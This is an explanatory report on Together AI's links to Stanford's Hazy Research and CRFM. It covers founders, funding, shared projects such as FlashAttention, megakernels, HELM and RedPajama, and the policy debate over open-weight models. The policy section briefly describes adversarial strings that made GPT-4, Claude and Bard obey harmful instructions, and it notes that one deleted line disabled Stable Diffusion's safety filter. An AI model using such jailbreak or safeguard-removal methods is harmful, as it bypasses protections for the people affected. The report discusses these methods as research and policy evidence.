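# Together AI and Stanford: its ties to Hazy Research and the Center for Research on Foundation Models

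## Who are Together AI, Hazy Research and CRFM, and which people do they share?

Together AI is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for AI and runs AI models for paying customers. Two of its founders, Chris Ré and Percy Liang, are professors at Stanford University. Ré leads Hazy Research, a Stanford lab that works on making AI models cheaper to train and run. Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a Stanford centre that studies and tests large AI models and advises policymakers about them. Several people hold roles at both Together AI and Stanford.

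### Foundation models and the companies that host them

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computation, can run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers buy access from them or from a cloud partner. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax in China, publish their weights. A model with widely available weights is an open foundation model. Any firm with the hardware can become a model host by running such a model on its own machines and charging for access, subject to the developer's licence.

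Together AI and most of the press call all such models "open-source". Liang reserves that term for the much smaller group of models released with their weights, their code and full information about their training data.

### What each organisation does

Together AI's legal name is Together Computer, Inc., a Delaware company, according to BTW Media's *Together AI and the margin test inside the GPU hour*. SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026) describes the company's simplest product as a service that lets developers run open models without configuring graphics cards or network equipment. Customers pay for this service per million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Zhou (2024), in *Together AI*, a profile for Contrary Research, reports that customers pay by the minute for dedicated hardware for a model, and that the price of fine-tuning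 (training an existing model further on a customer's own data) depends on the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it. Customers can also reserve whole clusters of GPUs.

Renting out GPU clusters contributes more to Together AI's revenue than its image as a host of open models would suggest. Sacra's *Together AI*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, attributes roughly 30 to 40% of revenue to the per-token business and the larger share to renting out Nvidia GPUs. Rental income depends somewhat less on open models, since a customer can use a rented cluster to train a private model. But much of the demand for rented GPUs comes from firms that fine-tune or serve models whose weights they can download, and these firms would have far less to run if developers stopped publishing weights.

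A company that hosts models also has a reason to employ researchers. Many hosts can offer the same open model, so they compete on price and speed. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and produces ten million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost 20 cents. Software that doubles the output cuts that to 10 cents, and the host can either lower its price or keep the difference. (These figures are illustrative, though Sacra reports rental prices of about $2 an hour for one common Nvidia chip.) In early 2024 almost half of Together AI's staff were researchers, according to Latent Space's *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*, a podcast interview with two of the founders.

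The research that lowers this cost is close to what Hazy Research does. Ré's laboratory works on machine-learning systems, the layer between a model's mathematics and the hardware that runs it. Ce Zhang, a co-founder of Together AI who has worked with Ré for about a decade, told Latent Space that the underlying problem, how to move less data, had stayed much the same through several generations of models. A GPU moves numbers between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and its processor often sits idle while it waits for them. When many machines train one model, they also have to exchange results over a network, which is slower still. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, can save a good deal of time by accessing memory less often. FlashAttention, the laboratory's best-known software, is a kernel of this sort.

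CRFM studies the models themselves: what they can do, how openly their developers release them, and what governments should do about them. Its best-known product is HELM, a framework for testing models on many tasks and measures. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) helps fund the centre and publishes its policy briefs. In its staff profile *Percy Liang*, HAI describes Liang's current focus as making foundation models more accessible through open source and more understandable through benchmarking (standardised tests).

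Hazy Research produces techniques that Together AI can use directly in hosting models. CRFM evaluates the kind of models that Together AI hosts and takes part in the policy debate over whether developers should be free to release them.

### How the company began

The founders started Together AI in June 2022, according to what Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive, told Latent Space. The company's own publications give the same year. In May 2023, Prakash wrote in *Together’s $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform* (2023) that "Chris, Percy, Ce and I first got together last year". An April 2026 press release (Together AI, 2026) also gives 2022, and in July 2026 Prakash counted back four years in Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026). The 2021 date that sometimes turns up is in the text of Sacra's profile, which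 also omits Zhang from the list of founders. The data box on the same page has 2022, so the earlier year looks like a mistake.

Prakash was the only one of the four from industry. He had written a popular open-source spam filter, built a company around it, and then founded Topsy, a social media search firm that Apple bought in 2013 for more than $200 million. Ré also sold a company, Lattice.io, to Apple in 2017. According to Zhou, Prakash worked at Apple until 2018, so the two overlapped there, but neither Zhou nor anyone in the podcast interview says that they met there.

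The better-documented link is Zhang, who did postdoctoral research at Stanford under Ré until 2015 and later held posts at ETH Zurich and the University of Chicago. Prakash and Ré had been discussing how to reduce the cost of building models. They thought data gave the big laboratories no lasting advantage, since everyone trained on some subset of the web, and that the barrier was the capital needed for computing. Ré then introduced Prakash to Zhang. Prakash told Latent Space that within five minutes he "was like, we are starting this company".

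The founders first planned to train models on GPUs scattered around the internet, which would be cheaper than using one purpose-built cluster. Each machine works out how the weights should change, the machines average their answers, and the process repeats. Over ordinary internet connections, the averaging takes up most of the time. Zhang had spent about ten years on ways to compress this traffic, which made the plan plausible. The company has since moved far from scattered hardware. According to Sacra, by 2026 it was running its own data centres and had agreed a deal in Saudi Arabia for 120,000 chips.

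It is less clear how Liang became involved. Zhou guesses that the academic founders met at Stanford around 2016, but according to the same profile, Zhang's postdoctoral work ended the year before. Before the company existed, Ré and Liang both co-wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" and described what such models might do and how they might go wrong. The report has more than a hundred authors, so it shows that the two belonged to the same research community but is little evidence of a partnership.

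Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, joined Together AI a year after its founding, having just finished a doctorate at Stanford with Ré as one of two advisers. *Welcome, Together AI!* (Keith and Zhao, 2024), a post for the investor Salesforce Ventures, lists the original four as the founders and says the company "brought onboard" Dao as chief scientist in the summer of 2023. The company now gives Dao the title of founder as well.

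### Who holds which post

The table lists each person's university work and their company title. The titles come from Together AI's team page, *Building the AI Native Cloud*, as of June 2026. Two of the people listed are not founders. Dan Fu, another former doctoral student of Ré, leads the company's work on kernels. Together AI's *Foundational research for production AI* lists James Zou among the company's researchers, under the heading "Frontier Agents".

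| Person | Role at Together AI | University role |
|---|---|---|
| Vipul Ved Prakash | Founder and chief executive | None |
| Ce Zhang | Founder and chief technology officer | Has held posts at ETH Zurich and the University of Chicago |
| Chris Ré | Founder | Professor at Stanford; leads Hazy Research |
| Percy Liang | Founder | Professor at Stanford; directs CRFM; senior fellow at HAI |
| Tri Dao | Founder and chief scientist | Assistant professor at Princeton (as of 2025) |
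| Dan Fu | Vice president of kernels | Assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego (as of 2025) |
| James Zou | Researcher on AI agents | Leads an AI for Science lab at Stanford and Together AI |

Prakash and Zhang run the company as executives. Ré and Liang remained professors, and the team page lists them only as "Founder", with no other job title. This suggests that neither manages part of the business day to day, but it doesn't show how much time they give the company, whether it pays them or whether they have a say in its decisions. Both are still involved in its research. They are on the research team list, and Liang co-wrote a recent paper there with Dao and Zhang on speeding up one kind of model training.

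Dao and Fu have each combined a senior company job with a faculty post, but neither post is at Stanford, so the company's main links to the university today are Ré, Liang and Zou. In an April 2026 press release announcing that it was joining a US Department of Energy science programme, the company placed Zou in a single lab "at Stanford University and Together AI" and introduced Liang as both a co-founder and the director of CRFM.

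Sources differ on Liang's rank. The HAI profile, which lists only university posts, gives it as "associate professor". The speaker biography for *Marin* (Liang, 2026), an invited talk at a machine-learning conference in April 2026, gives it as "professor", as does *Percy Liang*, a page from Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that Liang advises. The HAI page is probably out of date.

Liang also co-founded Simile AI, which uses AI to simulate human behaviour, and created Marin, a project to develop foundation models fully in the open. Besides Lattice.io, Ré co-founded SambaNova, which makes AI chips, and Snorkel AI, which sells tools for preparing training data.

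### How much money is at stake

Prakash announced Together AI's $20 million seed round in May 2023. The company raised $102.5 million that November, then $106 million in March 2024 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In February 2025 it raised $305 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Together AI notches $3.3 billion valuation after latest fundraising* (2025). The venture firm General Catalyst led that round, and the chipmaker Nvidia took part.

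In July 2026 the company announced its latest round, a much larger one of $800 million. It listed Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, first among the investors. The announcement gave no valuation, but Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the company, and SiliconANGLE both put the valuation at $8.3 billion, including the new cash. The $800 million therefore bought slightly less than a tenth of the company. The valuation had risen more than sixfold in a little over two years.

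Together AI said its annual bookings, the value of the contracts customers sign, had passed $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* (2026). Sacra estimates that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in February 2026, up from about $618 million at the end of 2025.

Investors have said openly that the academic founders were part of the reason they invested. Explaining their investment, Keith and Zhao called two of the co-founders "bona fide luminaries in the AI research community" and described the company's published research and models as "great tools to drive demand" for its platform. Investors naturally praise the teams they back, but the passage shows that at least one large backer expected published research to make money by attracting developers, some of whom would become customers.

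How much Ré and Liang personally stand to gain is harder to determine. The company's announcements of its 2023 and 2026 rounds don't give any founder's shareholding, and neither does the Salesforce Ventures post. As a private company, Together AI also doesn't have to file the yearly statement in which firms listed on a US stock exchange name their largest shareholders. At the 2026 valuation, each 1% of the company is worth $83 million on paper, but founders usually hold common stock, which tends to be worth less per share than the preferred stock that investors buy.

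## What have the company and the Stanford groups built together?

Hazy Research released FlashAttention in late May 2022, shortly before the founders started Together AI, so the company did not contribute to it. FlashAttention's first two authors, Tri Dao and Dan Fu, later took senior posts at the company. On later projects, the company and the Stanford groups worked together more. Together AI has given the lab GPUs to work on, turned some of the lab's code into a product, pooled computing for CRFM's benchmark and built training datasets with Ré and Liang.

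### FlashAttention

Attention is the step in a language model that relates each token to the others. For a text of n tokens, the model computes three matrices, Q, K and V, each with n rows and d columns. A model runs many such calculations, or "heads", side by side, and d is the width of one head, often 64. Each head then computes:

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

S is an n-by-n table with a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses those weights to average the rows of V.

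Standard software writes S to the GPU's large, slow memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the result, and reads that back to multiply it by V. With n = 8,192, S has about 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB per head at two bytes per entry. Each input matrix, at a width of 64, takes up only about 1 MB, so most of the traffic comes from S, which is far too big for the fast memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Nvidia's A100 chip has 192 KB of fast memory in each of its 108 processors, or about 21 MB in all, and estimates that this memory moves data roughly ten times as fast as the slow memory.

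FlashAttention never writes out the full table. It loads a block of K and V into fast memory, goes through Q block by block, computes the matching piece of the table, uses it at once and discards it. Softmax divides each entry by a sum over the whole row, but no single block contains the whole row, so the program keeps three running values for each row: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials so far (each measured relative to that largest score, to keep the numbers small) and the partial output.

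For example, a row with the scores 2, 1, 4 and 3 can be split into two blocks. After the block with 2 and 1, the largest score is 2 and the running sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹, about 1.368. The next block contains a 4, so the program multiplies the old sum by e²⁻⁴, which gives 0.185, and adds the new block's own e⁰ + e⁻¹. The total is 1.553, the same as if the program had processed the whole row at once. The program corrects the partial output in the same way.

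The result is exact, whereas many earlier methods for speeding up attention approximated the table. Training requires the table again to calculate how the model's weights should change, and FlashAttention recomputes it instead of storing it. This takes extra arithmetic but still saves time. On one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Dao and colleagues measured 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for standard attention, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

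Later versions moved away from Stanford. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the GPU's processors and roughly doubled the speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the method for Nvidia's newer H100. That chip is about 256 times slower at exponentials than at the operations in matrix multiplication, so softmax, which uses exponentials, can take half as long as the multiplications despite involving far fewer operations. FlashAttention-3 runs the softmax for one block while the chip multiplies matrices for another.

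| Version | Where the authors worked | Where they put the code | Share of the GPU's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Stanford (four of the five authors) | Hazy Research's GitHub account | 25–40% on an A100 |
| FlashAttention-2, July 2023 | Princeton and Stanford (Dao alone) | The account of Dao's own lab | 50–73% on an A100, 35% on an H100 |
| FlashAttention-3, July 2024 | Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton and Together AI | The account of Dao's own lab | Up to 75% on an H100 |

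FlashAttention-2 came out the same summer that Dao joined Together AI and may predate the move. Stanford still helped with that version. Dao thanked CRFM for computing, and Fu and Ré for their collaboration and feedback. FlashAttention-3 had no authors with a Stanford affiliation. The latest version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026), has six authors, including Dao but not Ré or Fu.

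With FlashAttention, Together AI mainly gained people from Stanford. The code gives the company little advantage by itself, since anyone can download it, including rival hosts. Dao also credits an engineer with adding it to PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building models. But Together AI employs Dao, who has worked on all four versions, and can adapt the method early when new chips arrive.

The company has also gained publicity. Together AI's (2026) post about its kernels team opens with the 2022 release and calls the paper the team's foundation. The company's site lists FlashAttention among its featured publications, and Together AI's *FlashAttention-3* advertises the 75% figure.

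### ThunderKittens and the megakernels

ThunderKittens is a library that makes fast GPU kernels easier to write by letting programmers work with small blocks of a matrix, matched to the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices. Together AI says it shortens a kernel of more than 1,000 lines to between 100 and 200. The company also says its team used the library in March 2025 to write fast kernels for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips within a week of getting access to them.

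Both organisations treat the ThunderKittens library as their own. Together AI's *ThunderKittens* describes it as the company's, while the post on the kernels team says the company developed it with Stanford researchers. At Stanford, Sul and Ré (2026), in *Retire the Abstractions*, call it "our beloved ThunderKittens" and promise to keep maintaining it. The acknowledgements in *ThunderKittens* (2024) thank Together AI "for making this work possible", without specifying what the company provided, and also list Stanford HAI and several federal agencies as funders. The exchange has continued with work on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sul and Ré promised kernels for it in August 2026, and a post on Together AI's research blog, with Fu among its authors, announces ThunderKittens for the same hardware.

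Megakernels grew out of the same line of work. A GPU normally runs a model as a series of kernels, about a hundred for one pass through Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. When the model writes a single piece of text, the GPU spends most of its time loading the model's weights from slow memory, and the loading stops between kernels. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues calculated in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) that an H100 could make about 1,350 passes a second if it never stopped loading. A pause of five microseconds per kernel would cut that to about 770.

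They solved this by merging the whole pass into one kernel, a megakernel. Each processor on the GPU works through its own list of instructions and starts loading the weights for the next one before finishing the current one. Because the processors no longer start each step together, the program keeps counters in memory to show when an instruction's inputs are ready. On an H100, the megakernel ran more than 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM, two popular programs for running open models. *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how the lab later extended the design to bigger models on several GPUs.

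Spector and colleagues thanked Together AI for the B200 and H100 GPUs used in this work, which they wrote "would not have been possible without them". The lab published its code, and the company turned the research into a product, Together Megakernel, which it calls the production version of open research "initially developed with collaborators at Stanford". One customer, which makes voice agents, needed the first 64 tokens of a reply within about 100 milliseconds. Its old system took 281 milliseconds, and the megakernel took 77. Together AI also helped this customer choose a model, so the megakernel may not account for the whole gain.

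By November 2026 Together AI had moved on from hand-written megakernels. Its *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* introduces Together Compiler, which uses AI agents to rewrite and merge a model's kernels. On a B200, the compiler's kernels ran Llama 3.2 1B at 2,118 tokens a second, 28% faster than the 1,649 reached with the hand-written megakernels. According to Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, engineers must approve the agents' code before it goes into production.

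The "we" in the company's title covers people from both organisations. Eight people signed the original megakernel post on Hazy Research's site: Benjamin Spector, Jordan Juravsky, Stuart Sul, Owen Dugan, Dylan Lim, Dan Fu, Simran Arora and Chris Ré. Ré and Fu already had roles at the company. Lim and Arora later wrote the company's introduction to Together Compiler with Reyna Abhyankar, according to Together AI's research blog. In a sponsor's talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Together AI cited the lab's megakernel posts as part of the background to the compiler.

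The speeds suggest that the megakernel the company used for comparison was close to the Stanford one. It ran at 1,649 tokens a second, or about 606 microseconds per token, and Spector and colleagues reported that one pass on a B200 took 600 microseconds in total. They put the theoretical limit for that chip at around 3,000 passes a second. If the company also generated one text at a time, the agents' code reached about 70% of that limit and the hand-written megakernel about 55%.

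Hazy Research had described a similar change three months earlier. Sul and Ré used AI agents to build a new megakernel without the layer of helper code that had made the first one manageable. They kept the megakernel, whereas the company dropped its hand-written ones. They still had to supply the main ideas, and they checked the agents' code against reference versions and tests. They expect AI agents to make libraries like ThunderKittens unnecessary, "probably next year, or maybe sooner". They think the tests and the knowledge of how the hardware behaves would remain valuable. If they are right, the company will rely less on the lab's libraries and more on the people who trained there.

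### HELM and the pooled computers

The company's main early contribution to its work with CRFM was computing power. In November 2022, five months after the company was founded, CRFM announced HELM, a benchmark that compared 30 language models on 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or judging whether a review is positive. CRFM could test closed models through their developers' own services, but it needed GPUs to run the ten open ones. Together AI's *HELM* (2022) reports that these ten models processed more than 11 billion tokens of input and generated 1.6 billion tokens of output. The work took over 60,000 GPU hours, with 20,000 used for the final run and the rest for testing and tuning.

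The computing came from the Together Research Computer, a network the company assembled from other organisations' machines. Its five partners were Stanford, ETH Zurich, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the Open Science Grid (a network through which US research institutions share computers) and the cloud firm Crusoe. University GPUs often sit idle except before major conference deadlines. The company counted more than 2,000 GPUs across the grid and the three university clusters, with hundreds often idle for several hours a day. At that rate the work is feasible but not quick, since 300 GPUs free for six hours a day would need about 33 days to supply 60,000 GPU-hours.

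Borrowed machines are awkward to use. The largest models had 175 billion weights and needed 350 GB of storage, more than four times the memory of even the larger A100. The company's software therefore split each large model across several GPUs. It had to match the pieces to the machines, which might differ in speed and network quality. A GPU's owner could also reclaim it at any moment, which might remove one part of a model while the rest was still running. To limit the loss, the software regularly saved its results to a shared file system and checked for machines that had dropped out.

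The designers could accept these delays because a benchmark needs many answers but none of them urgently. A chatbot's users would not tolerate such interruptions. HELM therefore suited the founders' original plan of using scattered GPUs better than it suited the hosting business the company later built.

The pool included Stanford's own idle GPUs, so some of the computing that the company arranged for a Stanford benchmark may have come from Stanford. Together AI doesn't break down the hours by partner. The company clearly added the software and access to other institutions' machines. In return, it could show that its network worked on a prominent project, and it used its published account to advertise the network and appeal for more partners.

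Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* also lists Liang, Ré and Ce Zhang, three of the company's four original founders, as authors. On its supporters page, Stanford CRFM thanks Together, Google and Microsoft for "compute", and Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for credits to use their models. The page doesn't give amounts or dates, so it doesn't show whether Together's support went beyond HELM's first run.

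HELM later grew to cover images, audio and medical tasks, and CRFM used it to publish leaderboards of recent models. The project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, which usually means software gets fixes but little new development.

### RedPajama

The RedPajama datasets are the clearest case of shared work between the company and both Stanford professors. Meta had released its first LLaMA models without their training data, and had described each source of that data in only about a paragraph. The RedPajama team tried to rebuild the dataset from those descriptions. The result, RedPajama-V1, contains about 1.2 trillion tokens. Web pages from the Common Crawl archive make up 878 billion of them, and the rest includes code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers.

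In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain how they filled the gaps in Meta's account. For example, Meta had not said which Common Crawl snapshots it used, so the team picked five. They first included Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used, but took it down "due to copyright issues".

To test the dataset, the team trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, called RedPajama-INCITE. They used Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 3,072 GPUs for the larger model. Summit's GPUs were old and lacked a number format that helps keep training stable. Weber and colleagues scored the models on HELM, CRFM's benchmark. The smaller model beat other open models of its size by 3 to 5 points, but the larger one scored 4.1 points below Meta's model. The team suspects that the hardware and the guesses about Meta's data both contributed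 to the gap.

RedPajama-V2 contains more than 100 trillion tokens of web text in five languages, from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. The team kept pages that most dataset builders would delete as poor quality. For about half of the text, it also published 46 measures of quality, such as how often a page repeats itself, so that other developers could choose their own filters. In tests with small models, the choice of filter affected performance, but even with the best filter, models trained on V2 performed slightly worse than similar models trained on RefinedWeb, a rival dataset.

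The team released both datasets, the code to reproduce them, and the INCITE models. This comes much closer to Liang's stricter definition of open source than publishing only the weights would. Other developers, including Snowflake, the non-profit research institute AI2, and Salesforce (whose venture arm invested in Together AI), have used the data to train their own models.

The author list makes it hard to separate the company's contribution from Stanford's. Of the 19 authors, 13 listed Together AI as an affiliation, including all three who listed Stanford (Liang, Ré and Fu). Stanford's other visible contributions were the HELM benchmark and some funding. Together AI keeps the code under its own GitHub account. The other partners included ETH Zurich, the Montreal institute Mila, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Ontocord.ai.

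It is unclear how much of that funding went into RedPajama. The acknowledgements list a grant from Stanford HAI along with federal agencies and many companies, including Google Cloud, Intel and Microsoft. The ThunderKittens paper has almost the same list, with the same HAI grant number, so it is probably a standard list of Hazy Research's funders. If so, the grant may have paid for the lab's general work rather than the datasets specifically.

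## What case for open models did Liang and his Stanford colleagues make, and how well does it hold up?

Liang and his colleagues argued that governments should judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models or existing technology. In 2023 and 2024 they found clear evidence of added harm from open image generators, but little for most other threats. The method is sound, and a US government report adopted a version of it. The reassuring findings on biology and hacking are less reliable now because they concerned much less capable models.

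### The documents and the decisions they addressed

In late 2023 several governments were deciding how to treat models with public weights. President Biden's executive order on AI had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on them. EU negotiators had just agreed the AI Act, which appeared to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to examine open systems. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a brief published by Stanford HAI in December, addressed all three. Liang was the last of its ten authors.

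They warned mainly about rules that treat all developers alike on paper but fall harder on open ones. Two US senators, for instance, had suggested making developers liable for harm done with their models. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who abuses it, but Meta can't do that to someone who has downloaded Llama 2. Watermarking rules would also be harder for open developers to meet, because the watermarks then available for language models did not survive fine-tuning. Requiring licenses for models that take a lot of computing to train would miss the image generators used to make fake sexual images, because those generators take far less. They also saw a perverse incentive in copyright law, since developers who publish their training data invite lawsuits that those who hide it can avoid. They often preferred to intervene downstream of the model, for example by screening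 people who order biological sequences.

In February 2024 NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions. A week later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out the argument in full. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the work, and Stanford CRFM's project page of the same name lists 25 authors from 16 organisations.

NTIA's report that July used the idea of marginal risk. Its *Background* chapter cites the Kapoor paper and a comment from Bommasani and others, but it also quotes more than a dozen other commenters who took up the idea, including Meta and Microsoft, so the Stanford group can't take sole credit. NTIA's test was also stricter than the group's. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and the risk from open models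 already in circulation.

NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them and preparing to respond, and chose the last. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict them "at this time", to collect evidence, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA did not conclude that open models are safe. It wrote that risks and benefits meeting all three conditions were hard to assess on the evidence it had.

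In October 2024 the journal *Science* published *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a three-page, peer-reviewed article with the same title as the brief and by the same ten people who wrote it. The article returned to the uneven burden of regulation, arguing that most proposals don't mention open models but may still damage the innovation around them. Four of the ten, including Liang, later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for a state working group.

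### Five properties and five benefits

Kapoor and colleagues start with what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. More people can get the model. They can customise it more deeply, train away its refusals, and run it on their own machines, so a hospital needn't send patient data to anyone else. The developer can't take the model back, and can't see or police what people do with it. A host such as Together AI knows which models its customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it, but anyone who wants to avoid that can run the model elsewhere.

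The authors derive five benefits from these properties, and qualify them.

| Benefit | How open weights help | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading power over what models may do | Users can set their own limits on a model's behaviour | The same freedom lets users remove safeguards |
| Innovation | Firms can adapt a model to private data or to other languages | Open developers generally lack the user feedback that closed developers learn from |
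| Science | Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat experiments on the same model | Many questions also require the training data |
| Transparency | Outsiders can examine a model for flaws | Weights don't reveal the data, the labour behind it or the effects on users |
| Competition | More firms can build products, and fewer products share one model's faults | The markets for chips and computing stay concentrated |

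There was also little evidence for these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the economic gains were "largely undocumented" and ask competition regulators to measure them. Anyone who wants proof of marginal risk before open models are restricted should be just as interested in how large the marginal benefit is.

### The marginal-risk framework

The framework adapts threat modelling, a standard exercise in computer security. An analyst works through six steps:

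1. Name the threat and the people who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two cases, one of which is the automated search for software flaws. Attackers, from lone hackers to states, already have good tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Although an attacker needs only one flaw and defenders have to worry about all of them, defenders can run the same tools first, protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders to report bugs.

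Liang and his colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. It was also unclear whether closed models would stop them, because honest programmers also ask models to find flaws in code. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 the code behind a recent vulnerability, both models found the problem. Language models were also helping defenders, since they could extend the reach of a popular fuzzer. The researchers therefore judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

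The other case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using techniques older than foundation models. Open models made the abuse worse because a user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and others can then use the result without expertise. Users can also easily get round an open model's safeguards, whereas a closed image generator can refuse such requests.

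The defences are poor as well. Many of these generators run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Governments and platforms can still pursue the specially tuned models and the images themselves, but much of the sharing happens on anonymous or encrypted channels. The authors judged the marginal risk considerable in this case and cited real victims.

The group also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found six incomplete. In October 2023, for example, researchers at MIT had reported that open models could supply information useful for making pandemic pathogens, and had urged policymakers to avoid the spread of weights. But they hadn't checked how much of this information was already on the web. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call the study "a cautionary tale" in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

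They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models raise the risk. We can also infer little about the wider literature from the count of six in seven, because the group assessed one study per category, and it didn't require the studies to compare open models with anything. The framework can evidently count against openness, since the seventh study, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step and found added harm, with most of the computer-generated material coming from open models in the Stable Diffusion series.

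### Limits and objections

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse, has no rule for weighing marginal benefits against marginal risks, and leaves out what society loses when a developer decides not to release a model. A low marginal risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish the weights.

A footnote also sets aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems escape human control. This is a large omission for readers who worry most about such scenarios, though it's not obvious whether including them would strengthen or weaken the case for open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open weights can reduce the risk of takeover by letting people outside AI companies do safety research. It concedes that open weights may also help outsiders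 make AI more capable.

A month before the Stanford brief, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the main opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms. But they worried about later models, and expected openness to help attackers more than defenders.

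Seger and colleagues based their argument on the difficulty of fixing a model after its release. A patch usually fixes a flaw in ordinary software completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Researchers often can't locate the source of a flaw in a model, and their fixes tend to be partial. No one can make people who already have a copy install those fixes, and malicious users have good reason not to. Safeguards can also be trivial to remove. Deleting one line of code disabled Stable Diffusion's safety filter. The cost of running a model does little to prevent misuse either. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could run it for about $4 an hour. They recommended holding back some highly capable models, at least at first, and giving researchers controlled access instead.

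Kapoor and colleagues replied by applying their six steps to the cybersecurity part of this work. They found that it identified no clear attackers, left out how common malware attacks already were and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't answer the forecast, because a model that nobody has released can't have a record of incidents. NTIA recognised this difficulty, writing that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after release, when it would be too late to recall the weights. Seger and colleagues have the better argument on this point, though it supports testing a model before release, including after deliberate fine-tuning for harm, more than it supports a general ban.

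Both sides of the debate can fairly cite the same 2023 research, in which researchers used open models to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful instructions when added to a request. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Seger and colleagues treat this as a danger of open weights, while Kapoor and colleagues list it among the safety research that open weights made possible.

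Small added risks can also build up. If developers release ten models in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, the total increase is ten points, even though each release seems almost harmless compared with the one before. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They found that at least six AI companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of competitors' models, which could let a company justify weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's.

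Williams and colleagues still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, the world before modern AI and the riskiest models already available. Against the older baseline, the tenth model in the example would show the full ten points. Kapoor and colleagues allow both kinds of comparison, with web search, which changes slowly, and with closed models, which improve every year. NTIA's third condition uses open models already in circulation as its baseline, so the objection applies more strongly to its version. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

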